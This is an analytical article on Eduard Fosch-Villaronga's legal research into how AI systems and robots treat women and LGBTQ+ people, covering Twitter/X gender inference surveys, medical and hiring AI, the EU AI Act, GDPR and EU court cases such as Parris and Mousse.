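# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga on Gender, Diversity and Inclusion in AI and Robotics Law

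## The research programme and the terms it uses

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga is a legal scholar who studies the regulation of robots and artificial intelligence (AI), especially in healthcare. He is associate professor and director of research at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Since 2020, he and various co-authors have argued that AI systems and robots often fail women and LGBTQ+ people because their makers picture the user too narrowly, and that banning discrimination is not a sufficient legal response. Their cases include software that guesses a person's gender, medical algorithms, hiring tools and exoskeletons, which are wearable robots that support or move the limbs.

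Fosch-Villaronga also helps write some of the rules he studies. In 2024 he became an expert at the Dutch standards institute NEN and joined the international committee drafting a new version of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, according to his Leiden University staff profile, *Eduard Fosch Villaronga*. He had already criticised that standard in print for overlooking differences between users.

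### Works and co-authors

"Queering machines" (2020), a short letter in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is an early statement of the programme. To queer something here means to question the assumption that people fit fixed, binary categories of sex, gender and sexuality. Fosch-Villaronga wrote the letter with Adam Poulsen and Roger Søraa. According to Leiden University's *Correspondence article by Eduard Fosch-Villaronga in Nature Machine Intelligence* (2020), they shared his view that researchers had barely looked at how machines affect LGBTQ+ people. Poulsen came from computing and was writing a doctorate in Australia on robots for older LGBTQ+ people. Søraa works in interdisciplinary studies of culture at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and had earlier examined how people assign gender to robots.

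Bart Custers, professor of law and data science at eLaw, joined the three for two articles about Twitter. The first, *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021), compared the gender the platform inferred for its users with the gender they reported in a pilot survey. *Accounting for diversity in AI for medicine* (Fosch-Villaronga, Drukarch and colleagues, 2022) examined what goes wrong when medical algorithms ignore sex and gender. Its team included Hadassah Drukarch, a legal researcher at eLaw, and Tessa Verhoef, a computer scientist at Leiden. Fosch-Villaronga also worked on exoskeletons from 2020 to 2023, first with Søraa and later with Drukarch, ending with a detailed criticism of ISO 13482.

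From 2022 Fosch-Villaronga led Leiden's part of BIAS, an EU-funded project on hiring software. Such software often analyses what applicants write, and it can inherit biases from the language models it is built on. CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists the project's main technical aim as a prototype recruitment tool that combines language processing with case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by comparing it with stored earlier ones. *BIAS*, a page of the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), lists nine participating institutions and a planned end date of 31 October 2026. During the project, Fosch-Villaronga wrote about fairness in recruitment with Carlotta Rigotti, a scholar of gender, law and technology. In a 2024 chapter, he and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a specialist in data protection law, argued against relying on non-discrimination law alone.

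The group then returned to Twitter, by then called X, and surveyed more than 1,500 users. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) reported how users felt about the platform's guesses about their gender, and a companion article in 2026 reported how often those guesses were wrong. Antoni Mut Piña is a researcher at eLaw. The newest project, Sex, Care & Robots (2026–31), concerns the sexual rights of people with disabilities.

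The letter and the medicine paper rely on argument and other people's studies. New data come mainly from the surveys, the exoskeleton tests and the research for BIAS.

### Sex, gender and sexual orientation

In the medicine paper, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues define sex as the category that others assign to a person at birth on medical grounds such as genitalia, chromosomes and hormones. It can be male, female or intersex, a term for people whose bodies do not fit the typical male or female pattern. They treat gender as the same thing as gender identity, a person's subjective experience of their own gender, which is linked to social, cultural and legal factors. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex on their birth record, and a non-binary person does not identify exclusively as a man or a woman. Sexuality, which lawyers usually call sexual orientation, is physical,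 romantic and emotional attraction to others.

The medicine paper does not define gender expression, but in the later survey Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use the term for the way people present their gender outwardly, through clothing, actions and other behaviour. The four notions can vary independently. A woman who wears men's suits may have a female sex, a woman's gender identity and a masculine gender expression, and one cannot tell from this whom she is attracted to.

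Much of the programme concerns software that conflates these notions. A gender classification system infers a person's gender from text, images, contacts or behaviour. Its developers usually train it on examples labelled only male or female, and take sex as the reference point. However, the system's input is mostly gender expression, such as a profile picture, a choice of words or a list of accounts that someone follows. If the result conflicts with the person's gender identity, the system has misgendered that person.

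Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge "considerable disagreement" between research traditions about these definitions, and in the first Twitter study they add that social demands and norms shape their own definitions too. The medicine paper defines sex as "assigned gender at birth" and gender as the experience of one's gender, so both definitions use the word "gender" without explaining it. It also describes sex as changeable through medical transition, which is true of hormones and anatomy but not of chromosomes, and a doctor may need to know about any of the three.

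A deeper disagreement concerns gender itself. The co-authors describe it both as something internal that only the person can report and as a social construction that people make together through roles and expectations. These descriptions are compatible, but they support different objections to software that infers gender from outward signs. If gender is internal, the software relies on the wrong evidence. If gender is socially constructed, outward signs are at least part of what it is, so the objection must be that the software interprets them through crude stereotypes.

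### Four kinds of rule

Non-discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age, disability or sexual orientation. In direct discrimination, the characteristic is the reason for the treatment, as when an employer sets a hiring program to discard applications from women. In indirect discrimination, a rule looks neutral but puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, if a warehouse hires only people taller than 1.75 metres, it applies the same rule to everyone but turns away far more women than men. Such a rule is lawful only if the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of reaching it. Neither form of discrimination requires an intention to discriminate.

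Software can easily produce indirect discrimination, because developers often replace what they want to know with something they can measure. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and others examined in 2019. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need. Less was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same need, so the algorithm rated black patients as healthier than they were. Characteristics such as sex, age and disability can also combine into a disadvantage that none of them explains alone, an idea called intersectionality.

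Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination in general, and Article 23 requires equality between women and men. Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen (2022), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, write that such articles translate into "direct obligations for AI designers". This is too simple, because the Charter is addressed chiefly to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. The ban applies to private developers mostly through EU directives and national legislation. The directives on sex and race extend to the supply of goods and services, while the one on sexual orientation, age and disability covers only employment, though many national laws go further.

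Data protection law governs whether and how an organisation may use information about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable individual, but not to anonymous data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. It must also keep the data accurate and limit them to what its purpose requires. Individuals may ask to see their data and have errors corrected. For the most serious breaches, authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

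No one may process special category data, such as data on health or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Gender is not in this category, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, so a platform that guesses it faces fewer restrictions. They also think it is unclear whether a guess counts as personal data, which would determine whether users can demand to see and correct it. There is a fairly strong case that it does count. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data, and a guess that a platform attaches to a user's account looks much the same.

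The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. In the top tier are prohibited practices, such as using facial images or other biometric data to deduce someone's sexual orientation. The next tier, high-risk systems, has two categories. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU product safety law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Systems such as chatbots are subject to a lighter requirement to let people know they are dealing with a machine, and most other software faces few specific requirements. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

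A system's class therefore depends largely on what it does and where. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2025) note in *Sex robots and the AI Act* that the Act never mentions sex robots, but that they could still fall into several of its classes, depending on their functions. The medicine paper and the chapter with Poulsen discuss the 2021 draft, so their criticisms may not apply to the adopted text.

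Technical standards are documents that set out, in as much measurable detail as possible, how to make or test something. Standards bodies write them, rather than legislatures. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national institutes such as NEN send experts, many from manufacturers and test laboratories, to a committee that drafts the text. The institutes then vote on it. Following a standard is voluntary.

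In the EU, a voluntary standard can still gain legal weight. Legislation sets a broad requirement, for example that a machine must not endanger its user. The European Commission asks a European standards body to supply the technical detail, and that body may adopt an ISO text. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows it then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

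The presumption does not cover dangers that the standard leaves out. The manufacturer is still legally responsible for them, but in practice a company that has met every clause has little reason to look for other dangers. This is why Fosch-Villaronga pays so much attention to what committees omit.

The AI Act relies on the same mechanism, but it is harder to write a test procedure for fairness than for the strength of a robot's grip. Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026) describes a conference panel on recruitment where Fosch-Villaronga and the other speakers asked how standards could go beyond technical benchmarks. They wanted worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities to help draft the standards, alongside lawyers and engineers.

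### Three levels of exclusion

Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen offer a scheme for finding where exclusion enters an AI system. They begin at the technical level, with the data and the categories. One of their examples is a program that Park and Woo trained in 2019 to tell men from women by their posts on a health forum. It learned that women used words such as "thank" and "bless" about twice as often as men, and that the reverse was true of "accurate" and "important". The program may label a man who writes warmly as a woman, and it cannot label a non-binary writer correctly because it has only two labels.

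At the community level, they ask who builds AI. They cite a 2020 study of AI conferences by Ana Freire and others, which found a large gender imbalance among authors and nobody from the least developed countries. The claim that a more varied team would build a fairer product needs separate evidence, and the chapter's evidence for it is indirect. It comes from research on jury deliberations, company research teams and other groups, not from comparisons of AI systems.

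The target-user level concerns the people a system is meant for and affects. The main example is Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" online text is. In 2019, researchers ran drag queens' Twitter posts through it and found that some of their accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white supremacists. Drag queens often reclaim insults as friendly banter, which the tool did not distinguish from real insults. A moderation system that relied on these scores could silence the people it was supposed to protect.

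Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen leave open whether the training data contained too few LGBTQ+ voices or whether the people labelling it had marked reclaimed words as abuse. Either way, the problem starts in the data, at the technical level, but it harms users. It is therefore better to treat the levels as places to look for problems than as separate causes. In their scheme, policy stands above all three levels because a legal rule can require better data, change who sits on a committee, or require a developer to consult users before the design is fixed.

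## Whether AI law should do more than forbid discrimination

A ban on discrimination is usually enforced only after the harm. The person harmed has to notice that a company treated them worse, connect this to a legally protected characteristic, and persuade a court. In *Queering the ethics of AI* (2023, published as a handbook chapter in 2024), Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri argue that this approach is too narrow and too late for AI. They want the law to intervene while developers are still designing the system.

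### The argument against relying on equal treatment

They begin by arguing that engineers like clear opposites, such as a light that is on or off, and carry the habit over to people by sorting them into male and female. For example, airport body scanners programmed only for male and female bodies tend to flag transgender travellers as anomalies, and an officer then steps in. Human intervention is a standard safeguard in AI ethics, but an officer without suitable training may make the encounter more distressing.

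Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri find the law similarly rigid. EU equality directives protect listed characteristics in listed areas of life, while software can sort people into groups that no legislator foresaw. *Fairness, AI & recruitment* (Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga, 2024) gives examples from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, including single parents, homeless people and people who move a computer mouse in similar ways. Applicants rejected for their mouse movements cannot rely on a listed characteristic, and probably never learn that they were grouped this way. The Court of Justice has also declined to lengthen the list, holding in 2014 that EU employment law does not protect obesity as such, though obesity may sometimes count as a disability.

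Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri trace these gaps to a "neoliberal" conception of equality, in which "individuals should be treated equally in similar conditions". On this view, people are independent and make their own choices, and the law only has to forbid treating like cases differently. They prefer the approach of Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist. She starts from the fact that everyone is vulnerable and depends on others, though poverty, racism or homophobia makes some people more vulnerable. In her view, the law should address that vulnerability even where nobody has treated two similar people differently.

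In practice, this leads to what the chapter calls vulnerability-sensitive design. Developers first estimate whom a system could harm and how severely, then involve representatives of the most affected groups in the main design decisions and use what they learn to improve the training data. Vulnerability comes in layers that depend on the situation. For example, a hiring tool that analyses speech may disadvantage an applicant who stammers, and more so if the interview is in her second language, but neither matters if she applies in writing. A developer can identify these disadvantages without first deciding which legal category she belongs to.

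The chapter also calls for audits that lead to actual changes. It asks for a "fluidity of law" that takes more account of marginalised people's perspectives, but stops short of a more radical proposal to tailor legal rules to each individual. The call for fluidity is the weakest part of the argument because the chapter does not explain who could sue or what a judge would have to decide.

### Disadvantages that appear only in combination

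The case for intersectionality is easier to test. Suppose that hiring software assesses 400 people, 100 in each of four groups, and shortlists the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Older applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Women and men have the same 50% chance of reaching the shortlist, and so do younger and older applicants. An auditor who checks sex and age separately finds nothing wrong, but an older woman is less than half as likely to be shortlisted as an older man.

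Most legal and technical fairness measures would miss this because they examine one characteristic at a time, according to WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), which draws on another EU-funded hiring project, FINDHR. Computer scientists have developed tests that check every combination, but just ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, many of them too small for reliable statistics.

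Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri also object that being black and transgender can bring a distinct kind of disadvantage, which a program does not capture by adding a score for race to a score for gender. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, likewise complain that AI research often reduces intersectionality to a narrow technical matter. This is a good reason to look beyond the numbers, but they are still needed, because we can see from the table that older women are losing out, even if we cannot see why.

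The Court of Justice considered a combined disadvantage in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). According to a case report, *ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination* (2017), David Parris lectured in French at the college from 1972 to 2010 and had lived with his male partner for over 30 years. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60 or retired. Parris turned 60 in 2006 and entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009. The law firm William Fry explains that Irish civil partnership law came into force only on 1 January 2011, after he had retired at 64.

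Parris therefore could not have met the condition under Irish law. A heterosexual colleague of his age could have married in time, and a younger gay colleague could still enter a civil partnership before 60. Only people who were both gay and of his generation had no way to qualify. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, concluded that this was indirect discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation, according to PILA's *Advocate General of the CJEU finds Trinity College pension scheme rules* (2016).

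The Court disagreed. On sexual orientation, it held that the rule was neutrally worded and that EU law could not force Ireland to recognise same-sex partnerships earlier than it chose to, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On age, it relied on an exception that lets pension schemes set age limits. It then held, as quoted by Thompsons Solicitors, that combining the two grounds created "no new category of discrimination" when neither amounted to discrimination on its own.

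The judgment partly supports Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri. Parris's two separate claims failed for reasons specific to pensions and marriage, which would not help an employer defend a shortlist. An older woman rejected by hiring software could often win on age or sex alone. The ruling would hurt her most in a case like the one in the table, where no single characteristic appears to cause a disadvantage.

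The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 narrows this gap. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex and another ground protected by EU equality law, and courts must be able to take it into account. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*. The directive would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age with sexual orientation and did not involve sex. It also concerns pay, so it helps an older woman who is underpaid more than one who is never shortlisted. Because it does not require employers to collect data on characteristics other than sex, a combined disadvantage may remain hard to prove.

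### What existing equality law can do

Other European legal scholars think equality law can do much to control algorithms if courts apply it well. If people who claim indirect discrimination establish facts that suggest it, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, so they need not understand the code. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the Court of Justice applied this to a pay system that employees could not understand. Once women showed that they earned less on average across a large enough group, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. Opaque software puts employees in much the same position.

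The Court has also dealt with proxies, which are neutral-looking details that stand in for a protected characteristic. An electricity company mounted meters more than six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but within reach elsewhere. The Court ruled in 2015 that a local shopkeeper could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma. The same reasoning could apply to an employer whose software marks down applicants from certain postcodes.

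Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in 2023 that some algorithms discriminate directly, which an employer can rarely justify. Amazon's abandoned CV-screening program, for example, reportedly marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". That word is so closely tied to sex that it is hard to call the rule neutral. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga repeat the more common view that AI rarely discriminates directly. That view may be too lenient towards employers.

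EU law also does more than require that similar people be treated alike, so the "neoliberal" label fits only part of it. Under the ban on indirect discrimination, a rule can be unlawful because it applies to everyone in the same way. Employers must make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, which means treating them differently. Member states may also allow positive action. In 1997 the Court accepted a German rule that favoured women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented, as long as the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri reject both formal equality and "substantive" equality, which concerns people's actual opportunities, but they do not explain why tools such as these are inadequate.

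Their complaint that the law reacts too late is stronger. Positive action is mostly optional, and a shifted burden of proof helps only those who already have some evidence. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company twice rejected without an interview, went to court to find out whom it had hired instead. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU law gave her no right to this information, although a company's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence against it. Applicants rejected by software usually know even less than Meister did.

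Philipp Hacker, another legal scholar, responded to this problem in 2018 by proposing to combine equality law with the inspection powers of data protection authorities. The authorities could then examine a system without waiting for a victim to find proof. This would address much of the case for earlier intervention without requiring lawmakers to replace the concept of equality.

### Remedies and the duty to combat stereotypes

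Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen propose three remedies. The first is to "gender" algorithms, meaning that developers should consider sex and gender deliberately, represent different groups equally in the training data and allow for more than two genders. But they also recommend gender-neutral data wherever possible. These proposals are compatible only if developers decide, for each task, whether sex or gender is relevant. Equal representation may also not be enough, because a hiring program trained on equal numbers of CVs from men and women will still learn to prefer men if past recruiters did.

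The second remedy is more diverse teams and design methods that involve users throughout a system's life. As with vulnerability-sensitive design, how well this works depends largely on who speaks for a group. The third remedy is more explicit policy. The two authors criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for mentioning gender equality only once and for lacking an intersectional approach.

Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen also appeal to two United Nations treaties. Article 5 of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women requires states to work against stereotyped roles for women and men. Article 8 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to combat stereotypes about disabled people. They treat these treaties too as directly binding on AI designers, but the treaties, like the EU Charter, are addressed to public authorities.

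The treaties are more useful for arguing what governments should do. One of the chapter's examples is Sona 2.5, a robot that delivered food in Indian hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its makers gave it what look like breasts and a skirt, which it didn't need for delivering food. The design suggests that caring is women's work, but it doesn't cause any patient or nurse to be treated worse than another, so a discrimination claim would probably fail. A duty to combat stereotypes could still give a government reason to set design conditions when its hospitals buy robots. A general ban on such designs would be harder to justify because it would also restrict what companies and artists may express.

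### The case for keeping diversity aims out of AI

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists intersectionality among the ideas it describes as a threat to reliable AI. The White House budget office issued instructions for agencies' contracts in December 2025. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies may still sell other models to private customers.

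There is a serious argument against requiring AI to be inclusive. A company that adjusts a model's answers to promote diversity makes a political choice for millions of people who never agreed to it, and it may make the answers less accurate. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War as black and Asian people, and Google suspended the feature that made them. A legal duty to be inclusive would also be vaguer than a ban on discrimination. Officials would have to decide which groups count and how much, and the next government could decide differently.

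This is a good argument against manipulating a model's answers, but a weak one against representative data and testing. If a medical program is less accurate for women, better data on women make it more accurate. The two sides do conflict where people disagree about what neutrality means, for example over how a chatbot should refer to a transgender person. Any default reflects a position, including one that a government calls neutral.

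The order on "woke" AI is also part of a wider change in US policy. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. So the US government has moved away from both diversity aims and the legal tool that many European scholars rely on.

### What the AI Act requires and what it leaves voluntary

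The final AI Act treats bias and inclusion differently. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

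Inclusive design is largely voluntary under the EU AI Act. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a general principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", under which AI development would include diverse actors and promote gender equality. The final text moved this wording to the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct on matters such as diverse development teams, the participation of affected people and the effects of AI on gender equality. These codes are close to what Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors want, but companies do not have to adopt them.

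Article 27 comes closer to making vulnerability-sensitive design binding. It requires some organisations to assess, before they use a high-risk AI system, which groups it could affect and how it might harm their fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, nor does it require organisations to give the affected groups a say in the design.

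The rules for recruitment and the other listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Equality and data protection law apply in the meantime.

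The postponement gives standards bodies more time to work out what an adequate check for bias involves. This was a major theme at a 2026 conference where Fosch-Villaronga and Rigotti joined a panel on AI at work, according to Leiden University's *The BIAS project at ICONS'26 in Dublin* (2026). The speakers discussed the bias work of the European committee that drafts AI standards.

### Recruitment as a practical test

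Recruitment shows why a standard of this kind is hard to write. In their review of research on fairness in hiring AI, Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga found that applicants tend to judge the procedure. They want relevant questions, consistent treatment, impartial criteria and a chance to show what they can do. Recruiters focus more on finding the person who best fits the job and the organisation. Applicants also disagree about software. Many trust it less than people, but some who often face discrimination at work expect it to be fairer.

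The review concludes that equality law, data protection law and the draft AI Act each regulate parts of the hiring process without defining a fair result. That is broadly right, although the law on indirect discrimination requires courts to look at results. Data protection law gives applicants some protection against decisions made solely by software. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. An applicant may then be entitled to human intervention. But like the officer at the airport scanner, a human reviewer may share the program's bias or simply accept its output.

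Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga end by recommending interdisciplinary research that involves the people affected. The BIAS project attempts this. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to April 2025, the project's partners interviewed recruiters and developers and ran a survey aimed at 4,000 people. They also held two rounds of workshops in their own countries, observed workplaces in Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Türkiye, and developed training for developers, recruiters, trade unions and civil society groups.

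The team also used what workshop participants knew about prejudice in their countries to develop ways of measuring language models' stereotypes in Dutch, Turkish, Icelandic and other languages. Bias tests built around English could easily miss these stereotypes. The researchers also used real cover letters to study how bias enters programs that assess applications. Involving the workshop participants is close to vulnerability-sensitive design, because people outside the technical team helped decide which biases to look for.

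The main product, the Debiaser, is meant to detect and reduce bias in recruitment tools, including biased patterns in job descriptions and CVs, according to SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment*. In April 2025 only early versions of its detection methods were available. Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* (2026) lists a live demonstration for June 2026. That month, Leiden University still described the technology as a proof of concept. A demonstration can show that the tool runs, but to find out whether it makes hiring fairer, researchers would have to compare the shortlists that employers produce with and without it, including for groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women.

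## When software should infer or use a person's sex or gender

Researchers can compare how hiring software treats women and men only if they know the applicants' sex or gender. This information can therefore expose unfair treatment as well as cause it, and whether Fosch-Villaronga supports using it depends on the setting. He and his co-authors argue that social media platforms should not guess their users' gender, but that medical AI should take sex and gender into account because diseases and treatments affect people differently.

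A rule in the medicine paper reconciles the two claims. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that developers should use information about sex, gender or race only in "specific and regulated applications, where it is proven they matter". Diagnosis can meet this test, while choosing advertisements will usually fail it. But the rule leaves open to whom the information must matter, so an advertiser could argue that gender matters to sales. The rule also covers only how software uses the information, not how software gets it. Much of the difference between the two claims arises because a hospital can ask its patients, while a platform guesses.

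### How software guesses gender

A gender classification system is trained on examples labelled male or female. It extracts measurable features from them, such as word frequencies, punctuation or hairstyles, and learns which are more common under each label. It then gives a new user the label whose examples the user most resembles.

Naive Bayes is one of the simpler methods. Suppose women use a certain word twice as often as men. If the program starts from even odds, one use of the word makes it 2 to 1 that the writer is a woman, a probability of 67%. Three such words, treated as independent evidence, raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If a man writes this way, the program assigns a high probability to the wrong label, and that probability rises as he writes more.

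In their article on the Twitter pilot, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a 2013 study that predicted gender from Facebook likes. Its predictions were right about 60% of the time with one like, 70% with five and 93% with around 250, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Programs that used only the text of tweets were right between 62% and 80% of the time. X does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell which features it relies on.

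Inverse reported in 2020 that Twitter said guessing users' gender helped people find interesting content, kept the platform safe and made advertising more compelling. Advertisers can tolerate mistakes, since a campaign that reaches the right people nine times out of ten may still be profitable, but users bear the consequences of the wrong guesses.

### How often the guesses are wrong

The pilot ran for four days in May 2020. The researchers shared a survey on Twitter, told people where to find the gender listed on their account, and asked whether it was correct. Of 109 respondents, 21 (19%) said it was wrong. The rate was 8% for straight men, 16% for straight women and 25% for gay men. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues concluded that the results confirmed their hypothesis that Twitter feminised gay men.

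That claim was too strong. The percentages for men come from 2 of 25 straight men and 6 of 24 gay men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and 43% of them were not straight. Most could not remember whether they had told Twitter their gender, so some of the labels may not have been guesses. The researchers acknowledged most of these limits and planned a larger survey.

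They ran it in November 2023 through Prolific, a service that recruits paid participants. The abstract of the 2025 article gives the sample as 1,523 people, but the methods section gives 1,553, which matches the survey data. To study the guesses, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues looked only at the 720 or so who did not report having given the platform a gender when they registered:

| Group | Wrong label | Share |
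|---|---|---|
| Men | 25 of 355 | 7% |
| Women | 47 of 367 | 13% |
| Straight | 24 of 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 48 of 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 38 of 637 | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 34 of 86 | 40% |

Some of the printed counts do not add up. For instance, the article gives 52 wrong labels for cisgender people, but its total and percentage imply 38. It also bases the last two rows on gender expression, although "cisgender" normally describes people whose gender identity matches their sex at birth. This blurs the distinction between gender expression and gender identity, which the same researchers accuse platforms of ignoring.

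When they analysed sex, sexual orientation and gender expression together, only gender expression had a clear effect. People with an unconventional gender expression had about one-seventh of the odds of being labelled correctly. This makes sense, because the software has information about how people present themselves, not whom they are attracted to. The result also suggests that the pilot's hypothesis about gay men was slightly wrong. The gap between women and men is also less certain, because it shrinks to 8% against 4% when people outside the two-gender framework are excluded.

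Altogether, 72 of these 722 men and women (10%) had a wrong label. Across the whole sample the rate was about 6%, a third of the pilot's figure. But about half of all participants said they had told the platform their gender, and for most of them the label was presumably their own answer. The 6% is therefore the share of accounts with a wrong label, and a poor measure of how well the software guesses.

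Even the 10% may understate how often Twitter's guesses are wrong, because most people in that group could not remember whether they had given a gender. Among the roughly 160 participants who were sure they had not, about 19% had a wrong label. The pilot may therefore have been roughly right about how often the guesses are wrong, while greatly overstating how many users they affect. The evidence supports the claim that Twitter is often wrong when it guesses, especially about people whose appearance or writing does not fit its assumptions, but not the claim that it misgenders a fifth of its users. Participants were mostly young Europeans and Africans answering in English, so the exact rates may not hold for X's users in general.

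### How users react, and whether to abandon the technology

About a quarter of participants were neutral on whether X should assume their gender. Of those who took a side, 74% were against it. Those X had labeled incorrectly were even more critical, particularly about being unable to remove the label. Many had not known that X guessed their gender, and one suspected that it had chosen "male" because of posts about research and politics. On a computer, finding the label took five steps and a password, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app.

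They converted the free-text answers into a seven-point scale by hand and did not measure how closely the coders agreed, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size. Many people who were labelled correctly also said they did not mind the practice. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues see this as a political problem, because the people harmed are too few to put much pressure on platforms or legislators.

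Others reject the technology itself. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes examined research on automatic gender recognition, which assigns a gender to people in photographs or videos. Of 58 technical papers, about 95% treated gender as having only two values and 72% as something that cannot change. Keyes argues that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because only the person concerned can say what their gender is. Even a system that is right 99% of the time can be used to overrule them, which is especially dangerous if it controls access to a toilet or changing room.

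Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, would keep such systems but let people correct how they are classified, much as someone can correct a stranger who calls them "sir". This could work on a social media account if the platform displayed the label prominently. It would not help a shopper when a camera classifies her to change the advertisement on a screen, because she never learns of the guess.

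Keyes's objection is weaker when nobody receives an individual label. A researcher may use such software to estimate women's share of speaking time on television, and the result may reveal a real imbalance, although the statistics won't show non-binary people. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues have moved closer to Keyes's position. In 2021 they recommended asking users rather than guessing without their consent, but they also discussed how to make classifiers more inclusive. By 2025 they were considering a ban on gender classification in some contexts.

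### Guessing, asking and correcting under EU law

The GDPR does not list gender among its special categories of data, which also matters under other EU laws. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special category data, but they can still use gender. The AI Act probably treats some software that infers gender from faces as high-risk. Words and likes are not biometric data, so a system that infers gender from them avoids the duties for high-risk systems.

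A platform still needs a legal ground under the GDPR. Twitter relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground that requires the processing to be necessary and the company's interest to outweigh the user's rights. In the pilot article, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues doubted that guessing gender was necessary. The Court of Justice strengthened their case in *Mousse* (January 2025). A French association had objected that the rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to buy a ticket online. The Court held that the company did not need a title to carry passengers and could greet everyone in neutral terms. It added that the risk of discrimination based on gender identity could outweigh the company's interest in personalised messages.

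*Mousse* was about asking customers for their gender, but a company that may not require this information to address them politely will struggle to justify guessing it to sell them things. The judgment also qualifies the pilot article's advice to ask users directly, since the question should be optional unless the service really needs the answer.

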